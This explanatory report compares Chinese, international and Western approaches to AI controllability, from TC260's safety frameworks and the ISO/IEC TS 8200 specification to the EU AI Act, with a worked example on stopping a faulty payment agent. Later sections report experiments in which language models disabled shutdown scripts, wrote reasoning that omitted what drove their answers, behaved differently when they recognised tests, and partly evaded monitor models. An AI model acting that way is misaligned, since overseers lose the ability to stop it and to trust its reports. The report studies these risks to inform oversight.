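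The same document also uses "loss of control" in its ordinary sense. Under risks to the economy and personal safety, TC260 listed self-driving cars and medical systems that fail or go out of control because of misuse or external attack. These systems have no aims of their own, and engineers have long experience with similar failures, such as a lorry losing its brakes.

The framework's measures suit this ordinary failure much better than the future risk. A table at the end matches each risk with countermeasures, and for uncontrollable AI it refers to one technical measure, efficient emergency controls for systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and fields that directly affect public safety or health. A hospital or power company could build these, but emergency controls in key sectors would do little about an AI that came out of a research laboratory or an online service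 and began copying itself and gathering resources.

Framework 1.0 is the most explicit of these documents about who should be in control, because TC260 wrote separate guidelines for four groups.

| Group | What it should do about control |
|---|---|
| Developers of models and algorithms | Use reliable alignment methods, so that risks to values and ethics stay controllable; be able to return commercial versions to an earlier state |
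| Service providers | Support users, through consent forms and service agreements, in supervising and controlling the AI; reserve the right to correct misuse or end the service |
| Users in key sectors | Audit controllability regularly; keep AI under human authorisation and control; be able to switch quickly to manual methods |
| General users | Choose reputable providers, read the terms and avoid excessive use |

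The controller here is an organisation such as a ministry, a power company or a hospital. Its staff should avoid relying completely on AI for decisions, record the cases in which they reject an AI decision, and analyse the differences. The record is useful because, if staff in a busy office have accepted every one of several thousand recommendations, a manager can look into whether the system is excellent or nobody is checking it.

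General users have much less control. They can pick a product and read the contract, but TC260 did not give them the power to suspend a system, which the Ethical Norms had given to "humans" three years earlier. The provider can end the service when it detects abuse. This arrangement seems realistic for a chatbot, since the company runs the model and the customer only sends it text. But it leaves the company with most of the practical control, although TC260 places the responsibility for supervision and control partly on users.

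The framework covers two other kinds of control without using the word "controllable" for them. TC260 warned that certain countries may use export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips, software and tools, the same supply chain risk that appeared in the earlier banking rules. It also called for registering AI systems that reach a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, or that serve specific industries, but did not name the body that would keep the register.

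### Framework 2.0: a principle and a final decision

TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, again during the annual cybersecurity week. According to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), the Cyberspace Administration guided the project, and participants included leading research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The preface attributes the update to technical progress "beyond expectation". It mentions reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and small open models that almost anyone can run.

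The new version adds a principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control (防范失控). *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports the view of Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, that the core objective has moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang called this a "major leap" in a commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's website. Its publication there suggests that the regulator was at least comfortable with his reading.

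The description of the risk changed less than this implies. In the 2025 passage that Jiang quotes, TC260 warned, as it had in 2024, of AI that acquires external resources, replicates itself, develops self-awareness, seeks external power and competes with humans for control. It added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence and that "it cannot be excluded". TC260 also moved the subject from the end of a list of ethical risks to the level of a principle and attached more measures to it.

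An appendix titled "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI" supports the new principle. Its first item covers loss of control. TC260 wants developers and operators to build human control into the critical stages of an AI system, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". Jiang reports that the appendix also requires value alignment, meaning that an AI's goals and behaviour should fit human values.

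Final authority is narrower than control over everything a system does. An AI may sort thousands of insurance claims by itself, provided that a person can decide the important ones and overrule it. Final authority is also narrower than the ability to take over, because an official can make the final decision without being able to operate the system. The critical stage is obvious in a single medical diagnosis but harder to identify when an AI agent carries out a long task in many small steps, because the agent may do something irreversible in a step that nobody marked as critical. The person with final authority also needs time and information to use it, which the formula does not guarantee.

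Version 2.0 gives that authority to "humans" without specifying which ones, as in 2021, and its new structure makes this even less clear. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, TC260 rewrote the safety guidelines and arranged them by life-cycle stage. This removed the separate guidelines for developers, providers, key-sector users and general users. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures across research, deployment, operation and use. Engineers can follow such a list more easily because they work in stages, but version 1.0 was clearer about whether the ministry, the software company or the cloud provider should have the last word.

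### Circuit breakers and one-click control

Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 proposed mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control (一键管控) for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker, like those on stock exchanges, triggers automatically when a measurement passes a limit. One-click control presumably lets a person restrict or stop the system with a single action. An operator would want both, because a person may notice trouble that no sensor measures, and an automatic limit works when nobody is watching. Geopolitechs calls these mechanisms kill switches, and lists others that help people recover from a failure, such as returning to an earlier version during development and keeping logs during operation.

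These are the most concrete controls in the Chinese documents so far. Framework 1.0 had asked only for efficient emergency measures, without naming any. The new mechanisms are also arguably the best match for the AI that TC260 worries about, since they are meant for extreme situations and not only for hospitals and ministries. But a switch works only if somebody notices the problem in time, the command reaches the system, and the system runs only on computers the switch controls. A model that had copied itself to other computers, one of the behaviours TC260 listed, would keep running after the operator used the switch.

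Open models raise a related problem. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run a copy, and the developer can no longer stop it. Sheehan and Singer consider Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of such models, including that criminals could use them to train malicious ones. They find TC260's remedy unsatisfying. It asked for stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from base models to the products built on them. An assessment may find a flaw before release, but it doesn't let anyone shut down every copy afterwards, so each person who runs an open model has to control their own copy.

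The framework also uses "loss of control" for a different risk, the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Extremists could learn from an obedient AI how to make a weapon. One countermeasure is to keep sensitive material out of the training data, which TC260 had already called for in 2024. A one-click switch does little once someone has the instructions, and an operator's final authority does little if the operator is the extremist. The older meaning from the 2019 white paper, controlling AI assets so that people cannot abuse them, fits this risk better than the human oversight in the appendix.

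### Grading by intelligence, use and scale

The other main addition in version 2.0 is a way to grade risk, since Framework 1.0 had only the general idea of grading AI systems. TC260 proposed grading a system's risk by its level of intelligence, what people use it for and how widely they use it. SESEC lists the five resulting grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

A system can rank high on one of the three factors and low on another. If a city uses a language model to write tourist leaflets and a power company uses the same model to help balance the grid, the intelligence is equal but the second use is far more dangerous. A simple program that recommends products to 500 million shoppers has little intelligence and a harmless purpose, but an error in it affects a very large number of people. Grading by use alone would be simpler for regulators, but it would miss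 the risk of losing control of a highly capable system, which could cause trouble even in an innocuous application.

TC260 meant the grades to lead to measures suited to each level of risk, so a system's grade could eventually determine how much human control it needs. For example, a rule might require one-click control from the fourth grade upwards. The framework leaves such rules to regulators in each sector, who are to adapt the grading to banking, health care or transport. Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as still high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". But ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on it, which SESEC calls *Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*.

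A standard on circuit breakers could give Framework 2.0 more force, as a standard did for TC260's document on generative AI. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also guidance, but expect the Chinese system to turn its version into standards and regulatory tools much faster. Framework 1.0 is a closer precedent. In January 2025, four months after its release, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to put it into practice, and by October 2025 some of those on labelling AI-generated content were in effect. But the Cyberspace Administration already wanted labelling for its own reasons, so this is weak evidence of how quickly a standard on circuit breakers would follow.

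Geopolitechs attributes the yearly updates to how the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI. The agency has been in no hurry to issue new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and it keeps its influence over the field through TC260. On this account, the framework partly takes the place of legislation. The passages on control may still be sincere, but a developer who ignored them would face no direct consequence.

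TC260 may have written its passages on loss of control partly for foreigners, who care more about runaway AI than Chinese censors do. It published an official English translation and presented the first version of the framework as a way of carrying out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Sheehan and Singer still conclude that the framework's main audience is domestic. TC260 released the framework at a Chinese cybersecurity event, although the United Nations General Assembly met the following week, and China used the UN meetings to present a different initiative. The first version had also led to standards in China. Their case is persuasive for the framework as a whole but less decisive for the sentences on loss of control, which could easily serve both audiences.

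### What Chinese experts mean by loss of control

Hong Yanqing, the Beijing Institute of Technology professor who interpreted the new principle as a guard against runaway AI, considers the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes in version 2.0. In an explainer that Sheehan and Singer quote, he writes that the update has brought "existential risks" into policy considerations. His two examples are people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI evolving uncontrollable behaviour. Like TC260, he groups abuse by humans with loss of human control.

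Sheehan and Singer treat explainers like Hong's as useful evidence of how influential scholars understand the framework, though "not a perfect proxy" for how officials will apply it. Geopolitechs is more sceptical about scholars' influence, finding that many academic debates on AI governance have had limited effect on policy. Hong was also commenting on a document that already existed. His reading is good evidence that Chinese specialists take the loss of control seriously and read the words literally, but it doesn't show that the Cyberspace Administration will put those risks ahead of political content, which has driven its binding rules so far.

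Wang's commentary mixes the two concerns more openly. He says the aim is to hold the "bottom line" of national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Western researchers on AI risk might name the last of these, but would seldom list it with social stability, which in Chinese official language includes the political order. Sheehan and Singer make a similar connection when they list among the party's fears that AI could escape human control "and therefore the party's". On that view, the party has its own reasons to want AI that humans can stop, and does not need to choose between the two goals unless they conflict.

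Chinese literature contained no definition of 失控 ("loss of control") for AI, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Writers generally define control and treat whatever falls short of that definition as loss of control. The page that CISS put online on 20 January 2026 still gives this finding, four months after Framework 2.0 had made preventing loss of control a principle.

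The glossary describes control as directing something and keeping it within bounds, which requires assessing it clearly and accurately and being able to correct what it does. An operator who cannot tell what a model is doing therefore lacks control, even if they can shut it down. This helps explain why Chinese drafters so often list explainability next to controllability. TC260 made the same connection in Framework 1.0, warning that opaque models make it hard to correct errors quickly.

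The glossary also divides loss of control into two dimensions. In the first, the system no longer works according to the rules or to people's wishes. In the second, people can no longer operate and manage it. Either can occur without the other. A trading program that places absurd orders is out of control in the first sense, but its owner can still shut it down. If a company loses the passwords to a program that works perfectly, the program still follows its rules, but nobody can change them. A circuit breaker limits the damage from the trading program, but it doesn't help the company without passwords unless the breaker has a separate access route. Value alignment aims to prevent the misbehaviour. Framework 2.0 contains measures for both dimensions, but no definition that an evaluator could use to determine when either has occurred.

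### The documents compared

| Document | What controllability means | Who should be in control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry alliance's draft pledge (2019) | People can supervise a system and promptly take it over | "Humans"; signatories must make it possible | Voluntary |
| TC260 white paper (2019) | Ability to control AI assets and so prevent abuse; includes verifiability and predictability | Not named | Research and recommendations for standards |
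| TC260 ethics guide (2021) | Loss of control is an ethical risk to prevent | Not named; the guide addresses developers, manufacturers and deployers | Non-binding practice guide |
| Ethical Norms (2021) | People can decide for themselves, and can decline, leave or suspend AI | "Humans"; suppliers must let users leave | In effect since publication, without penalties |
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | A quality of AI technology that should keep improving | Not named in the call for controllability | Diplomatic proposal |
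| Framework 1.0 (2024) | AI stays under human authorisation and control, with a manual fallback | Users in key sectors | Non-binding technical document |
| Framework 2.0 (2025) | Humans keep the final decision at critical stages and have emergency switches | "Humans" | Non-binding technical document; a grading standard is in preparation |

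## What makes an AI system controllable in the technical sense?

An AI system is controllable in the technical sense when a person or another system outside it can find out what it is doing and change that while it runs. Chinese drafters asked for this ability from 2019 onwards but gave evaluators no way to test for it. International engineers went further, defining controllability in 2022 and publishing a specification on it in April 2024, seventeen months before TC260 released Framework 2.0.

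These engineers work in SC 42, the AI subcommittee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. Compliance with its documents is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

### The international and the Chinese definitions

ISO/IEC 22989:2022, SC 42's terminology standard, defines controllability as a property that allows "a human or another external agent to intervene in the system's functioning". Jeon's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page for the subcommittee's experts, reproduces the definition. Intervening can mean stopping the system, slowing it down or correcting it. The external agent may be another program, and a system is controllable even if nobody ever intervenes.

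ISO/IEC (2022) also distinguishes "automated" from "autonomous" systems. An automated system functions without human intervention under specified conditions. An autonomous system can change its own goal or its intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. By this definition, most products sold as "autonomous agents" are only automated, because their owners can still intervene.

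China's terminology standard for AI, GB/T 41867-2022, was published on 12 October 2022 and took effect on 1 May 2023. It seems to follow the international standard closely on terms related to controllability. A Tsinghua CISS working group drew on the Chinese standard for a glossary published in August 2024, which describes a predictable system as one whose output people can make reliable assumptions about. SC 42's definition of predictability is nearly identical. The Chinese standard's definition of controllability is probably also close to SC 42's, but the glossary doesn't confirm this, because the working group took its definition of that term from two foreign ministry position papers and a 2023 guide to standards on AI ethics.

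The working group treats *kekongxing* (controllability) as another name for "human control". It says people should exercise judgement when a system is developed, deployed and used, so that they can effectively guide, supervise, evaluate, suspend or terminate what it does. It also calls for an accountability mechanism under which humans bear the final responsibility.

The Tsinghua definition is more demanding than SC 42's. A thermostat that switches off an overheating server would satisfy SC 42's definition by itself. Under the Tsinghua definition, someone would also have to show where human judgement came in, perhaps in choosing the temperature limit, and who is responsible for the result. The word "effectively" makes the definition stricter still, because people can't effectively stop a system if nobody knows how to use its stop button.

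A 2022 Chinese working paper on autonomous weapons, reproduced in the glossary, shows what can go wrong when a definition relies on the ability to stop a system. The paper lists five features of an "unacceptable" weapon, one of which is that nobody can terminate it once it has started. A weapon apparently must have all five to count as unacceptable, so one with a working stop command would not qualify, however poorly its operators understood what it was doing.

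Control engineers use the word in an older, stricter sense. In the *controllability* entry (2013) of Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, a system is controllable if suitable inputs can move it from its initial state to a desired final state within a finite time. SC 42's definition for AI includes neither a desired state nor a time, so a company that could correct its system only after a week's delay would meet it.

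### How the specification came about

BSI, the British standards body, put the proposal for the specification online for comment as *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*. The proposal argues that SC 42 wanted more than a definition because deep neural networks lack a full explanation, which makes a system's behaviour uncertain. It calls for planning in advance the points at which control can pass from the system to someone else, and says this transfer "should be easily executable" within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity.

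The published specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), softens the proposal's passage on the transfer of control. It says that the transfer "ideally" stays within reasonable limits, and that designers "can" consider the exact points of transfer, where the proposal had "should". The ISO/IEC catalogue lists the full text at 159 Swiss francs, but anyone can read the definitions and the start of the overview in a free preview.

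SC 42 deliberately left open who is in control. The draft of ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023) states that it "does not predetermine who or what is in charge of the controlling". The published version replaces "predetermine" with "presuppose", without changing the substance. Its definition of a controller requires a human controller to be "authorized" but does not settle who grants the authority. The same kind of switch could serve a nurse who halts a faulty pump or a ministry that orders a chatbot offline. Chinese drafters who wrote that "humans" should be in control left a similar gap, but SC 42 acknowledged its gap in the introduction.

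The public documents do not show what part Chinese experts played. The foreword credits SC 42 as a whole, the proposal does not name the country behind it, and the draft's cover names only the working group and its secretariat, the American National Standards Institute. The shared vocabulary is weak evidence of Chinese influence, because engineers everywhere use the word "controllability". ISO/IEC (2020), an overview of trustworthy AI, already had a section on controllability that covered "human-in-the-loop control points".

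SC 42's drafters also explicitly distinguish this meaning from control in risk management, where an organisation controls a risk when it can restrict the activity that causes it. China's 2014 banking rules used "controllable" in the risk-management sense. A bank could keep its risks controllable in that sense with a good contract and a spare supplier, but to meet SC 42's definition it needs a system that responds to intervention.

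### States, control points and the transfer of control

SC 42 sets two conditions for calling an AI system controllable. The system must be able to represent its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes.

A *system state* is a stage of operation that can be identified from internal parameters or observable characteristics. The payment agent might have the states "paying", "waiting for approval" and "paused". Designers define this short list by dividing up the continuous variation of many underlying numbers. SC 42 recommends states that have a meaning in the business, last long enough for tests, and can be observed by qualified people through tools such as logs. A defined set of operations should also be able to put the system into each state.

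A *safe state* neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including uncertain ones. So if the accountants cannot tell whether the agent is paying genuine invoices, they should treat it as unsafe until they find out. A stable state may also be unsafe, for example when the agent keeps paying the wrong supplier. Stopping a system does not always make it safe either. If the agent also pays wages, pausing it on payday leaves the staff without money, and a self-driving car that stops in the fast lane endangers everyone behind it. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which state an intervention should lead to.

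SC 42 uses *out of control* only for an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions. An agent that pays fraudsters but still obeys a pause command is unsafe, but it is not out of control in this sense. Under the 2025 Tsinghua glossary, it would be out of control because it no longer does what people want. A Chinese report of "loss of control" may therefore describe an incident that an engineer working with TS 8200 would call a fault.

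A *control point* is a part of the interface where someone can apply a control. It can be a software function, a physical switch or a subsystem that receives signals. The payment agent's control points might be a pause command, a spending limit and the bank credentials, which the company can revoke. A *span of control* is the set of control points that serve a particular purpose. The accountant's span may include the pause command and the spending limit, while only the IT department can revoke the credentials. If the pause command fails at night, the accountant has to find someone in IT.

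When control changes hands, three things happen:

1. The current controller releases its control points, which SC 42 calls *disengagement*.
2. The new controller takes them over (*engagement*) and may confirm that the handover has worked.
3. The new controller uses a control point, for example by pausing the agent.

The first two steps make up the *transfer of control*. SC 42 notes that a transfer does not entail applying any control. An accountant who has logged in and received the confirmation has not yet changed anything, so the agent continues to make payments.

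The *cost of control* consists of the resources spent on it, such as time and energy, and its effects on the outside world. Pausing the payment agent takes an accountant's time and delays payments to honest suppliers. The transfer also requires someone who is on call and knows the system. A company that looks only at the price of the switch will underestimate the cost of control.

Both sides can be uncertain during a transfer of control. The accountant may not know whether the last payment has left the bank, and the agent may have no record of whether the pause applies to a half-finished batch. SC 42 defines an *atomic operation* as one that a system is guaranteed either to perform or not to perform. If each payment is atomic, the accountant may still need to check whether the last one went through, but it cannot have been partly made.

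The specification ends with verification and validation. *Verification* uses objective evidence to confirm that a product meets its specified requirements, and *validation* confirms that it meets the requirements of its intended use. To verify the agent, the company could send the pause command a hundred times and measure how long the payments take to stop. To validate it, the company could introduce a fault during an ordinary night shift, without warning the accountant, and see how much money the company loses. The agent could pass the first test every time and still fail the second. SC 42 includes functional and non-functional tests, and "retrospective validation", presumably for systems already in use.

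### A worked example: how many payments go out?

Controllability also depends on how quickly people and monitoring tools can detect a fault and stop the system. Suppose the agent makes 40 payments a minute and a fault makes every one wrong. Monitoring software takes 30 seconds to detect the fault, and a person needs 90 seconds to take over and another 10 to stop the agent. In those 130 seconds, about 87 wrong payments go out.

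If an automatic circuit breaker like those in Framework 2.0 stops the agent one second after detection, the fault lasts 31 seconds and about 21 wrong payments go out. The table adds three variations.

| Arrangement | Detection | Takeover | Stopping | Total | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person stops the agent | 30 s | 90 s | 10 s | 130 s | about 87 |
| The same, with a faster takeover | 30 s | 30 s | 10 s | 70 s | about 47 |
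| The same as the first, with faster detection | 5 s | 90 s | 10 s | 105 s | 70 |
| A breaker stops the agent | 30 s | none | 1 s | 31 s | about 21 |
| A breaker with faster detection | 5 s | none | 1 s | 6 s | 4 |

When a person has to step in, most of the delay comes from taking over, so training and a better handover help more than better monitoring. Better monitoring helps more with a breaker, because 20 of the 21 wrong payments go through before the problem is detected. Cutting the breaker's reaction time to half a second would prevent almost none of them.

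The general condition is that detection, transfer and action must together take less time than the harm:

time to detect + time to transfer control + time to act < time until the harm

In some cases it is obvious how much time is left before harm occurs, as when a car drifts towards a wall. For the payments, the company has to choose a limit. If it can absorb 25 wrong payments, there are 37.5 seconds to stop the agent. The breaker can do this in time but the person cannot, even though the agent obeys both perfectly. If the company cut the agent's speed to 4 payments a minute, the person would have more than six minutes, which is easily enough. Slowing a system down can therefore make it controllable without any change to the switch, though here the suppliers would wait longer for their money.

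If the breaker's false alarms stop the agent three times a day for ten minutes each, 1,200 payments wait every day. The accountants may then raise the threshold or switch the breaker off.

SC 42 would accept the breaker as a controller even though the company installed it together with the agent. It regards a controllable AI system as a "system of systems", in which one part does the AI's work and another provides the control, and it counts the second part as the external agent. This is convenient for engineers, but it also means that a company could show that its agent is controllable without having anybody on duty. That would not satisfy the Tsinghua working group and others who equate controllability with human control.

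### What the standard leaves unsettled for advanced models

The worked example assumes that the monitoring software detects the fault. If nobody detects it, the other two times do not matter. A fault that begins when the office opens and goes unnoticed until the end of an eight-hour day causes 19,200 wrong payments, even if the stop command then works in ten seconds. A test of a stop function, such as the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, measures only the last of the three times, not whether the operator will notice the fault.

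Noticing errors is especially hard with large general-purpose models, which answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks for many kinds of user. TS 8200 borrows an engineering definition in which control means monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output and correcting the difference. This is feasible for payments, because each one should match an invoice. But when a model writes a legal opinion or reorganises a large program, there is no expected output. The supervisor has to judge the work, which may require nearly as much skill as doing it.

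The list of states causes a similar difficulty, because designers can name the states of a payment agent but not those of a model that people use for almost anything. Since uncertain states are unsafe by definition, a strict reader could conclude that a model whose inner workings nobody understands is always in an unsafe state. Most engineers would probably call that too strict and rely on what they can observe from outside. SC 42 allows a system to represent its state through observable characteristics, and it recommends controllability especially where a technique cannot be fully explained. This approach works only if the observable characteristics reveal the fault.

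Ordinary software writes a log of what it did. A language model's account of its own work is more output from the same model, so it may not be accurate. Experiments published in 2025 showed that the reasoning a model writes out before an answer sometimes omits the information that determined the answer. Operators therefore need records that the model does not write, such as a bank's own list of payments.

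People also tire of supervising. An agent may take thousands of steps in one task and ask permission for many of them. After approving hundreds of harmless requests, most people will stop reading them carefully. Developers increasingly use a second model to monitor the first, which fits SC 42's definition because the controller may be "another external agent". In tests where researchers planted bad behaviour, such monitors detected much of it but not all. Someone also has to check the monitor, and a person who cannot keep up with the agent is unlikely to keep up with a monitor that raises many alarms.

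The second condition, that the system accepts and executes instructions, is easier to meet but not certain either. In some 2025 experiments, language models working through a set of tasks altered or disabled a script that was going to shut them down. The results depended heavily on how the researchers worded their instructions, and critics called the set-ups artificial. The models may have been finishing their assigned work, without any preference for staying on. The reason for their behaviour matters for predicting what models will do in future, but it makes little difference to an operator whose command has failed.

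SC 42's specification does not clearly cover a system that works as built but gets round an instruction in order to complete its task. It gives four examples of why a system may be out of control: interrupted communication, a defect, limited resources and security. The list is open-ended, but none of the examples fits this case. Chinese writers have come closer. Tsinghua CISS quotes a 2025 white paper on the safety of AI agents, in which an agent's behaviour runs out of control because of a mismatched objective, a failure of resource management or "evolutionary drift". The first and third causes lie in what the agent pursues.

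Designers can partly protect themselves by placing control points where the agent cannot reach them. Bank credentials that only the IT department can revoke are a stronger control than a pause command in the agent's own software, because the agent cannot pay without the bank. This works well as long as the agent needs something that only the company can provide, but less well when the agent has access to many tools and accounts, since the company has to know about all of them. A successful stop test also doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop in real use, because some models can recognise that they are being tested, and researchers have found that this may change how they behave.

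A general-purpose model also has several controllers with different spans of control. A company can pause its own agent but has no power over the model behind it. The developer can withdraw the model, but that would interrupt service for every customer at once, including those for whom it works well, so the developer may hesitate even when it suspects a serious fault. SC 42's vocabulary makes it possible to describe this situation precisely, but its definitions leave open who should decide.

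In the 2025 Tsinghua glossary, the military lawyer Li Qiang proposed that an AI system is out of control when it does not run according to the goals people expect, or when people cannot exercise effective supervision and intervention. Because supervision must be effective, a working stop button is not enough if nobody can tell when to press it. The definition cannot serve as a test, because Li did not specify how effective the supervision has to be.

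He also suggested borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its operations. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular acts. Applied to AI, an operator who approves each payment an agent makes has effective control over the payments, while one who sets a budget and a goal and leaves the agent to work for a day has at most overall control, even if the agent would obey a stop command at any moment. As agents take on longer tasks, more operators will have at most overall control.

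## Where do Western and international lists put human control?

Western and international lists cover much of what Chinese drafters call controllability, but they rarely use the word as a heading. Most put the supervision of AI under human rights, oversight or accountability, and the power to stop a system under safety. The US Defense Department's "governable" principle comes closest to the Chinese wording.

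### Six lists and the Chinese one

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019, ten weeks before the Chinese principles. Human agency and oversight is the first of its seven requirements. The group describes three ways to arrange oversight:

- With a *human in the loop*, a person can intervene in every decision cycle. The group considers this in many cases neither possible nor desirable.
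- With a *human on the loop*, people can intervene during design and monitor the system in operation.
- With a *human in command*, people oversee the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

The group adds that a system needs more testing and stricter governance the less oversight people can exercise over it. Its checklist for developers includes a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. Developers should also say whether aborting ends all or part of the process or hands control to a person. The Chinese committee's fifth principle contains nothing this specific.

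The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. The 2019 version named a "capacity for human determination" as one safeguard for human rights and democratic values. In 2024 the governments changed this to "human agency and oversight" and added, under robustness, security and safety, that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. China is not an OECD member, but it belongs to the G20, whose ministers endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's on 9 June 2019. China had thus accepted the phrase about human determination eight days before its own committee published a list that included "controllable".

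The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), and controllability is not among them. Under "safe", NIST mentions the ability to shut down, modify or intervene in a system that does not behave as expected. As a matter of management, organisations that follow the framework also define who oversees their AI and who is responsible for superseding, disengaging or deactivating systems that perform badly.

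The British government's white paper *A Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation* (2023) has the least on control. Its accountability and governance principle calls for effective oversight of the supply and use of AI, which mostly concerns how companies manage the technology. Under its contestability and redress principle, people should be able to challenge a harmful decision, but only after the system has made it. In 2025, the government set a higher standard for its own departments by making "meaningful human control" one of the ten principles in its *AI Playbook*.

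UNESCO's member states, including China, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. Under its principle of "human oversight and determination", both individuals and the public can provide oversight. People may choose to rely on AI, but the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains theirs, and as a rule they should not cede decisions over life and death. In 2025, TC260 similarly wanted humans to have final decision-making authority.

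The US Defense Department adopted five AI principles in February 2020, the last of which is "governable". Under it, the department committed to designing AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to being able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. Four months earlier, its advisers on the Defense Innovation Board had proposed "human or automated" disengagement. The department left out those words, so its text permits automatic disengagement but doesn't mention it.

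| List | What it asks for on control | Heading | Property or duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's expert committee (2019) | Systems become more controllable; capacity for *anquan* assessment and *guankong* grows | Safe and controllable | Mainly a property |
| EU expert group (2019) | People can intervene, override the system or decide not to use it | Human agency and oversight | Both |
| US Defense Department (2020) | Ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | Governable | A property that the department undertakes to build |
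| UNESCO (2021) | Humans decide when to cede control and keep ultimate responsibility | Human oversight and determination | Mainly a duty of states |
| NIST (2023) | Ability to shut down, modify or intervene; assigned oversight roles | Safe; governance and management functions | Both |
| United Kingdom (2023) | Effective oversight of the supply and use of AI | Accountability and governance | Duty |
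| OECD (revised 2024) | People can override, repair or decommission systems; human agency and oversight | Robustness, security and safety; human rights and democratic values | Both |

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU has turned its experts' first requirement into law. Article 14 of the AI Act (2024) requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. High-risk systems include software for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts or medical devices.

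The provider must enable the people in charge of oversight to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
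5. intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The first three items on Article 14's list concern what the overseer knows. The last corresponds to controllability in the ISO/IEC specification, and both texts use the phrase "safe state". Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the user acts on it, although lawmakers allowed exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

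Article 26 separately requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, for example, the vendor must make it possible to overrule the ranking, and the employer must appoint someone with the authority and knowledge to do so.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duty would have started on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July, postponed it. It now starts on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

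The Act also lets a national authority order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system if it finds that the system presents a risk and breaks the rules. The company normally has no more than 15 working days to comply. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall takes the system out of use. If the company does not act, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system in its own country. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

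These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, so European authorities could remove systems from the market before companies had to install a stop function. Until the high-risk duties begin, an authority can hardly order a hiring program off the market for lacking a stop function. It can more easily act against practices that the Act has banned since February 2025, such as social scoring. EU lawmakers placed these powers under market surveillance rather than human oversight, although a Chinese drafter might well call them *guankong*.

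### What comparisons have counted

Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 prominent sets of AI principles in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and sorted the contents into eight themes. "Human control of technology" appeared in 25 of the 36 documents (69 per cent), which tied it with the promotion of human values as the least common theme. Fairness appeared in every document, and privacy and accountability each appeared in 97 per cent.

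Fjeld and colleagues counted three things under human control: human review of automated decisions, the ability to opt out of them, and more general calls for people to stay in control. A bank's promise that customers can ask an employee to reconsider a refused loan would count, although it gives them no control over the software. A call for a reliable emergency stop, however, could easily fall under safety and security, a separate theme that appeared in 81 per cent of the documents. The 69 per cent figure is therefore a poor measure of how many drafters wanted controllable systems.

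*The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, reviews 84 documents and identifies eleven principles, none of which is control. The nearest is probably freedom and autonomy, which they found in 34 documents. Because these two studies use different categories, readers will get different answers from them about whether "the West" has a principle of human control, even though the researchers looked at many of the same texts.

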